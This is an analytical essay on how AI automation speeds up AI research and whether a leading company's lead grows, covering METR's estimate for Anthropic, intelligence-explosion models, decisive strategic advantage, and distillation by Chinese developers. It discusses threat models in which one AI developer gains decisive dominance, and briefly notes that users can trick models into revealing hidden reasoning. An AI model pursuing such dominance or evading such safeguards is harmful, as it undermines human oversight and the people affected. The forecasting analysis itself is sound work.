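The superhuman coder in AI 2027 works 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. If coding takes half of research time, this coder would make research about 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times for a coder who works ten times as fast. The difference is small because almost all the remaining time goes to work other than coding. A competitor with only moderately good AI coders would therefore get nearly the same benefit.

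Human review can limit the speedup from automated coding. In October 2026, Ars Technica reported a study, summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software. People had to check the extra code, which used up the time the agents had saved.

The ceiling holds only if researchers keep working in the same way. When code takes almost no effort to write, they can write more of it to save effort elsewhere. A researcher who once thought hard about which of 20 variants to build can now build all 20 and compare them, if there are enough chips to run them. Thomas Kwa of METR considers what would happen if nothing could replace the work other than coding. A commenter on Kwa's post spelled out that if this work initially took half of researchers' time, code output could at most double, unless people were writing code they did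 not need. A larger increase would mean that code was replacing other work, or that much of the extra code was of little use. Another commenter had seen the latter problem in product development, where a team could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

AI is also helping with more than code. Agents at OpenAI now handle many of the technical problems that researchers used to take to their colleagues. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, that several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. For a forecast, the p in the formula should therefore cover everything AI can speed up, which is a larger share than coding alone and is growing.

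### How much faster Anthropic is going

METR's assessment avoids this arithmetic by measuring how fast the models improve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for progress on well-specified tasks were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

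Other reasonable choices of data and method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their actual ability, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased internal models make a sustained acceleration much more likely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

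METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but readers cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Progress may also be too uneven for one number to describe. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same change on a machine-learning test in which models had no outside tools, although there was too little older data to be sure. Developers can most easily train models with automatic checks in programming and mathematics, so progress could double there without doubling in research judgment.

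Even so, a doubling of overall progress would imply a far greater speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra reasons backwards from METR's figure in several steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. Suppose both used to contribute equally. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double, because (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
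2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace.

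Cotra estimates that automated coding speeds up AI research roughly tenfold, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many staff would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to fit the result. But METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging such things. The result also depends on the equal weights in the second step. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, a threefold speed-up in finding methods would take about 4.8 times as much labour instead of nine.

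A tenfold gain in labour would be hard to get from coding alone. By Amdahl's law, even if AI made coding instant, coding would have to have taken up at least 90% of research time. So if Cotra is roughly right, AI at Anthropic must already be doing a good deal of the other work.

### Experiments, chips and judgment

Automated coding cannot remove the limit that chip supply places on AI research. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Both their use of coding agents and the company's computing power had grown, and OpenAI does not separate the two effects.

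An episode that summer suggests that chips were scarce. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop, as one would expect if they had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. When chips are scarce, AI that writes experiments faster mainly makes the queue longer. Scarcity also gives an advantage to whichever company has the most chips, and rivals cannot copy that advantage as they can copy a method.

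Better judgment would ease the shortage, because researchers who pick the right experiments need to run fewer of them. So far, humans supply most of that judgment. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote between January and August. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose the research priorities. Developers find this skill harder to train, because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good.

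### The software intelligence explosion

If AI gets past these limits and can do every part of AI research, each improvement in AI might speed up the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, provides a simple model of this. The model starts from AI that can fully replace human researchers, which is a higher bar than human-level coding AI.

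In the model, better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, which increases research effort. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The balance between these two effects is described by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose software has just doubled in efficiency, so the company can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did. Therefore

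time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is exactly 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes just as long. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty and each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, the difficulty wins and progress slows. With a first doubling of three months, chosen for illustration, the next ones would take this long:

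| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 months | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 30 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 months |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10 months |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. Even when r is 0.7 and there is no explosion, the company reaches that level in two and a half years. But a company that started with r above 1 would keep accelerating until it reached some limit outside the model.

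To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For large language models, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months, though part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on a halving time of six months for both training and running efficiency. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1 and an explosion is plausible.

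The comparison is crude because r depends heavily on how fast research effort grows. If software doubles every six months, r is 2 when effort doubles every 12 months but 0.67 when it doubles every four months. Measuring effort by the number of researchers also leaves out the huge growth in computing power for experiments over the same years. If much of the past progress came from bigger experiments, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the historical record implies.

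On the other hand, measuring only efficiency leaves out some of the most valuable advances, such as training models to follow instructions, which let models do things they could not do before. Counting these advances would raise r.

Eth and Davidson identify two bottlenecks: the number of experiments that fit on the chips, and the months it takes to train each new model. They expect both to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an explosion, because better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. The AI Futures Project's coding milestone comes well before that stage. Even after a company had fully automated its programming, r could matter little because humans would still be choosing the experiments.

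### Can more labour replace chips?

The dispute over bottlenecks comes down to a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for labour and computing power in AI research. The difference it makes is enormous. If the two inputs start with equal weight and the supply of chips is fixed, research effort rises as follows:

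| σ | With 10× the labour | With 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |

At σ = 0.5, this is exactly Amdahl's law with coding at half of research time. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. Whitfill and Wu show that in that case a software intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. At σ = 1 with equal weights, an explosion would require r to exceed 2. When σ is above 1, the threshold for r is the same as in Eth and Davidson's model.

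Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power each company used for training, to see how companies respond when computing gets cheaper relative to staff. If companies shift their spending heavily towards chips, chips can probably do some of the work of people.

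The simplest version of the model gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour and computing power replace each other easily. Another version, which counts experiments close to the size of a company's largest models instead of raw computing power, gives σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

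The same data support opposite conclusions because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models come to need 100 times as many units, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout this period. If the relevant price is that of computing, they were using it in place of people as it got cheaper, but if it is that of a large experiment, they spent more of their budget on experiments even as these got more expensive, so they must have had no good alternative.

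Which version is more accurate depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Somewhat better data support the simple version, but adjusting for the size of training runs changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

Whitfill and Wu had almost no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a serious weakness in both versions, but especially in the experiment-counting one, where it implies that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed.

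Anthropic's recent progress is some evidence against the most pessimistic case, in which σ is close to zero. In that case, extra AI labour could not have sped up the search for better methods by much, yet METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration. AI might have helped researchers learn more from small experiments, which would ease the bottleneck for a while. But Anthropic's number of chips was not fixed, and a doubling of speed could still be close to the maximum.

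## Does faster progress make a lead larger or smaller?

If AI speeds up research at every leading company, the leader's capability lead will probably grow, but its lead in calendar time may stay the same or shrink. Much depends on the source of the extra speed, because a company benefits from its own earlier work before its rivals do, while published research and models that anyone can buy help every company at once.

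### A 30-year lead in a few months

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 from the history of technology and war. Several times in the past 300 years, he thought, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier, because its ships or aircraft had made the older ones useless. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else would therefore have had a decisive strategic advantage. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a much shorter lead should do:

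30 years ÷ 10 = 3 years
30 years ÷ 100 = 0.3 years

Technology companies quite often have leads of that size. No country ever got 30 years ahead, but secrets leak out of whole economies, and Kokotajlo thought a single company could keep its secrets for a few years.

In a simple model by Kokotajlo, the leading project can pull away from the runner-up even if the rest of the world finds far more innovations in total. Each project either publishes its innovations or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ones, but only the finder can use a hoarded one, so the leader is whichever project has hoarded the most. Kokotajlo offered the model in answer to the usual objection that one company would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined.

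In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and has six months of that lead left midway through. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress in the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, they equal only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead equals 30 years only if progress is 60 times as fast. For an eight-day lead, like the one Claude Fable 5.2 had over GPT-6.2 Astra, progress would have to be nearly 1,400 times as fast.

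### Two cars on a motorway

Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. His model showed that the leader's hoard of secret ideas would grow, and he had taken this to mean that the leader would also stay years ahead. But if everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead. Roughly,

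clock-time lead = capability lead ÷ follower's speed

Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

Suppose two AI companies follow the same path three months apart, and capability means something measurable, such as the efficiency of their software.

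| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability ÷ follower's | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2 | 3 months |
| 1 month | 8 | 3 months |

Each row assumes a steady pace. If the pace changes, the effect on the ratio depends on whether returns to research accelerate or fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as an elasticity, the percentage increase in the rate of new ideas when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, growth speeds up by itself, as it does when r is above 1 in Eth and Davidson's model.

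The next table shows the leader's capability divided by the follower's for three elasticities. The follower is always three months behind on the same path, and growth starts at about 8% a month in every column.

| Leader's month | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 21 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 4 |
| 23 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 16 |

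With fading returns, the follower narrows the proportional gap without copying anything. With accelerating returns, the same three-month lead matters little at first but enormously later. The values in the last column would reach infinity in month 24, so some limit would have to slow growth before then.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a less extreme example. A country takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but needs about 15 of them to get halfway. By Gan's equations, a follower three months behind on the same path would trail by about 4% of the distance when it started and by about half when the leader finished. The 18 months is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

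Accelerating returns may not last. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides how strongly better AI improves research by how quickly further progress gets harder. A small advantage grows from one development cycle to the next when this ratio is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. In Burtsev's simulations, the ratio eventually falls below 1 as researchers exhaust a given approach, although a new approach could raise it again.

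The length of a cycle also limits how fast a lead can grow. However fast a company works, its lead can multiply by at most that ratio in each cycle, because an improvement has to go into a new AI system before it can help with the next improvement. With a ratio of 1.5 and six-month cycles, a lead could grow to at most 2.25 times its original size in a year.

### When the leader speeds up first

The most common story about a runaway leader involves a threshold, such as the full automation of AI research. Suppose two companies are two months apart, and the leader reaches a threshold that makes its research six times as fast. Before the follower gets there, the leader makes

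2 months × 6 = 12 months

of progress at the old pace. Its capability lead has grown from two months' worth of progress to 12.

But then the follower crosses the threshold as well. If its research also becomes six times as fast, it covers those 12 months' worth of progress in two months. The clock-time lead is two months, exactly what it was before, so the companies are still two identical cars. The leader gains time only if the follower gets a smaller boost:

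| Follower's speed after the leader's two months | Time to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|
| 6 times the old pace | 2 months |
| 3 times | 4 months |
| No speed-up | 12 months |

Computing power is one reason the boosts might differ. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that if an improvement helps both sides equally, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power still has a tenth afterwards. So a follower short of chips could have equally good AI researchers but run far fewer of them, and the lead would then keep growing in both time and capability.

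A sixfold speedup is within the range that forecasters take seriously. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. If progress were ten times as fast, a two-month lead would be worth 20 months of progress at the old pace.

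Two months may be too short to get the full benefit, though. Training a new top model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, so the leader might not finish one. It could still use its AI for quicker improvements, such as making existing models cheaper to run, but 12 months of progress looks optimistic.

The follower might also cross the threshold without building the necessary AI itself. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train a GPT-9 without having paid for either of the intermediate models. Commenters replied that OpenAI could keep its best models for internal use or limit how much outsiders can run them. The leader's head start therefore lasts until the follower can use AI of that quality, whoever built it.

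### When most ideas are public

Kokotajlo changed the motorway analogy to allow for shared progress. Suppose the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. In the analogy, 90% of the first car's acceleration then comes from a strong wind that hits both cars at the same moment, instead of three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows a little, but the gap in time shrinks a lot.

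Some algebra shows by how much. Suppose progress becomes m times as fast, and a share s of the acceleration, in proportional terms, comes from each company's own earlier progress. The leader gets that part first, so it stretches the gap, while the shared part leaves the gap alone. For a small lead,

capability lead is multiplied by m^s
clock-time lead is multiplied by m^s ÷ m

If progress becomes ten times as fast and the leader starts three months ahead, the results are as follows, with capability counted in ideas:

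| Share from own progress | Capability lead | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 times as large | 3 months |
| 50% | 3.2 times | 29 days |
| 30% | 2 times | 18 days |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 11 days |

This is a serious problem for the 2019 argument. For a lead of 0.3 years to equal 30 years of progress at the old rate, the leader must still have that lead when progress is 100 times as fast. That requires 100 times as many secret ideas. If only 10% of the acceleration comes from the leader's own work, its stock of secret ideas grows by a factor of 1.6. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

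A lead measured in months can shrink even when nobody's AI is improving. Gan considers two countries that both pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to close it, compared with 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

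A company that does 5% of the world's research will still depend mostly on its own ideas if everybody else keeps their results secret. In Kokotajlo's model, the leader's clock-time lead stays fixed when all projects keep all their ideas secret. Leading AI companies do keep a good deal secret, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. But they also sell models that their competitors' engineers can use, which helps those competitors progress too. Nobody has measured how much of a company's progress comes from its own secret work and how much from advances that its competitors share.

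In Burtsev's simulations, when laboratories share little, the one with the strongest internal feedback gradually pulls away from the others. When they share a lot, the whole group can accelerate even though no laboratory could keep accelerating alone. The group that shares gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while the secretive laboratories take 6.1 years. Burtsev chose these settings for illustration, but the results show that very fast progress across the field need not leave any laboratory far ahead.

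### Leaks that do not speed up

The best reply to the retraction is that copying may not accelerate as much as research does. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may change slowly while AI research speeds up. A company could then accumulate many more secret ideas before any given one got out.

Gan's model makes it possible to work out how much this matters. The follower improves through its own research and also copies a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. At constant speeds, the gap settles at

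gap = (leader's speed − speed of follower's own research) ÷ share copied per month

Suppose the leader gains 10 units of capability a month, while the follower gains 2 through its own research and closes 10% of the gap each month by copying the leader. The gap settles at 80 units, or eight months of the leader's progress. Now make both companies' research ten times as fast. If the follower still closes only 10% of the gap a month by copying, the gap grows to 800 units, which is still eight months of the leader's progress. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays at 80 units, which the leader now covers in 24 days.

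Slow leaks could therefore preserve a lead in clock time even if progress speeds up greatly, much as Kokotajlo originally supposed. He agreed that this "probably" makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he was unsure whether it outweighs the automatic shrinking of the lead.

A copying rate of 10% a month is close to Gan's, which is based on a judgment rather than a measurement. The judgment comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lead because the follower would run out of things to copy. In Gan's model, copying must account for 81% of the follower's initial progress to fit both numbers. The simpler version of the model gives 94% with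 a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead, so the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed lead.

### One company with a large share of the research

Kokotajlo also thought that progress might be very uneven. He wrote that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

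This differs from the earlier table, where a three-month lead shrinks to 18 days at 30%, because the table assumes that the follower gets as much from its own research as the leader did at the same point. If the leader instead gains 100 ideas a year, 30 of them secret, and its rivals have only the 70 public ones, they fall 30 ideas further behind each year, which is about five months of progress at their pace. If only 10 of the 100 are secret, they lose about six weeks a year. A 30% share could therefore build a substantial lead over several years, as long as no rival has a comparable secret programme.

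That condition looks hard to meet. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. Shares of computing power are only a rough guide to shares of research, because much computing power serves customers or has nothing to do with AI. Still, several companies appear to have significant shares, which is very different from one company having 30% and its rivals depending on its publications.

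### Which lead matters for dominance?

A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky" on this point. If only ideas mattered, the retraction would be less damaging than it looks, because a lead in ideas still grows slightly when most research is public, though far too little to turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one.

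What a leader can do to its rivals depends on how much better its AI is and how long it has to use that advantage. Suppose a company's AI is eight times as good as its rival's, and the company is three months ahead. If it needs a year to turn that AI into factories or weapons, the rival will have AI as good as the leader's original system for the last nine months of that year. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of personal research notes on Issawiki, points out that the leader will have a better system by then. But the leader will face the same delay in putting that system to use. Construction and manufacturing are unlikely to speed up as much as software research, at least at first. So a leader may not have enough time to use its capability lead, even if that lead is growing quickly.

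A short lead could be enough if the advantage were large and quick to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) considers American AI that is one to two years ahead of Chinese AI. It argues that if the American models had passed the threshold of superintelligence while the Chinese ones were still approaching it, China's strength in robots and drones would look less impressive. This argument depends on a sharp threshold, because if abilities arrive gradually, as Christiano argued in 2018, the leader has only slightly better tools.

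The leader may also be ahead in the wrong capability. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" advantage, across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in one important capability. Since ideas get harder to find in each area, developing a tall advantage takes resources away from everything else, including the ability to innovate. A company that used its AI mainly for AI research might have the world's best researchers and still lag behind a rival that had spent the same months on cyberattack or drone production.

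## How do rivals catch up, and can the leader stop them?

Followers can read published research, hire the leader's staff, train on its models' answers, build on open-weight models or steal its files. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough for them to work it out themselves. The leader can slow most of this down. Its strongest defence is to keep its best model off the market, but it then loses customers and investment. Computing power is much harder to copy than ideas, so a rival with good researchers but few chips may stay behind.

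### Ideas and the people who know them

Published research helps everyone, including the leader. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and companies worldwide built on it. DeepSeek has published training methods that American companies can use. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas helps followers much more than it helps leaders.

Secrecy protects a method less than one might expect, because rivals can see from a successful product that the effort is worthwhile. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners achieved after the first had done it. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released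 their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, used about a tenth of o1's training compute, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is right.

A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if copying gave them everything they needed.

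Researchers who change employers can bring those details with them. But researchers move in both directions, and the leaders pay better. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement between the two countries therefore probably helps the United States more than China. The pay gap between American companies is presumably smaller, so know-how can more easily flow to whichever company is behind.

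Automation could weaken this channel. If AI agents did most of a company's research, fewer people would know how its methods worked. The company could monitor everything its agents wrote and erase their memories, and no competitor could hire them away.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible output. Today, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, it usually means training on the stronger model's written answers, which any customer can collect. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four uses for a stronger model:

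- It writes new problems and solutions to train on.
- It sets out its reasoning step by step, so that the weaker model can imitate it.
- It removes errors and duplicates from existing training data.
- It grades the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Grading is especially useful for programming. A simple script can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a program still does everything it used to after being rewritten in another programming language.

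The most detailed accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its AI model, Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, answers acceptable to Chinese censors |
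| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Rivals can therefore start copying a model almost as soon as it goes on sale, though training on its outputs takes longer.

Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and other request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check those records. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

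Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. Chinese officials said much the same to American officials at a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

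### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who dated Fable 5's release to 1 July and Kimi K3's to 15 July and congratulated the company on training a frontier model in 15 days. Several AI experts complained that the US officials had offered no evidence and pointed out that a model's output is not under copyright.

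Xian's reply weakens the claim that Fable 5 was the main source of Kimi K3's abilities. Epoch AI dates Fable 5's debut to early June, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to use it. But a developer can add distilled answers late in training, and Moonshot could have collected them from older models. Anthropic had reported the 3.4 million exchanges five months earlier.

Moonshot also denied the broader charge. In 李's Chinese-language report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's corporate business, attributes Kimi K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. Moonshot reports that structural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was otherwise hostile to the model, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. The Chinese government also insisted that its AI industry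 had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

But on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can distil heavily and also invent a better architecture.

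### How much does distillation help?

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a follower reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. The evidence is patchy, and results depend heavily on the skill. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time. The small model still scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%. On hard science questions, it scored 34% to R1's 72%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A follower can therefore copy a narrow skill with little computing power, but it needs a bigger model and more chips to copy a broad set of abilities.

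If the saving is three- to fivefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would in effect have 30% to 50% of the leader's, which is a large improvement but still short of parity. The follower would also need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, because imitation alone doesn't produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

CNAS thinks that distillation matters a great deal, partly because competent companies in a fierce market would not put so much effort into it if it were useless. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 6.4 billion tokens. But the three campaigns differed greatly in size. If the exchanges were of similar length, MiniMax collected at least 120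 billion tokens and DeepSeek fewer than 4 billion. The comparison with R1 therefore shows how much data MiniMax collected, but it is weak evidence about how much DeepSeek depended on Claude.

American officials believe distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues, by contrast, that stopping it would not massively hamper Chinese developers. Two people familiar with those developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

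Measuring the effect of distillation cleanly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are also ambiguous. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because they focused on skills that customers pay for. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the model's weak results on cyberattack tasks as support for the distillation allegations, but a company that simply neglected cybersecurity would get the same results.

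American companies' efforts to make distillation harder provide the closest thing to a test of how much rivals depend on it. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account of one model, but it suggests that at least some developers rely on the technique. Despite the safeguards, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent developers, because the big Chinese technology companies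 have plenty of their own data.

### Why distillation is hard to stop

To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts that send large numbers of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skill. It also checks some customers' identities more strictly and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Many American developers hide their models' full reasoning, although CNAS notes that users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation.

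Companies that use Claude in China buy access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed suspicious requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Developers also can't watch all the places where they sell their models. Amazon's cloud service offers Claude to its customers and promises them that it won't share their questions or the model's answers with the developer. A rival can spread its requests over several such services, so that each sees only some of them. A developer could refuse to sell through cloud companies, but it would lose a lot of business.

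### Open models and stolen ones

Safeguards of this kind don't work on an open-weight model, because anyone can run it on their own computers. The American company Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently, then started fine-tuning it with data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that this was lawful, while using Claude or GPT in the same way would have broken their terms. If Kimi K2.5 got some of its ability from Claude, as Anthropic's accusations might suggest, then Thinking Machines legally acquired a little of that ability through Kimi.

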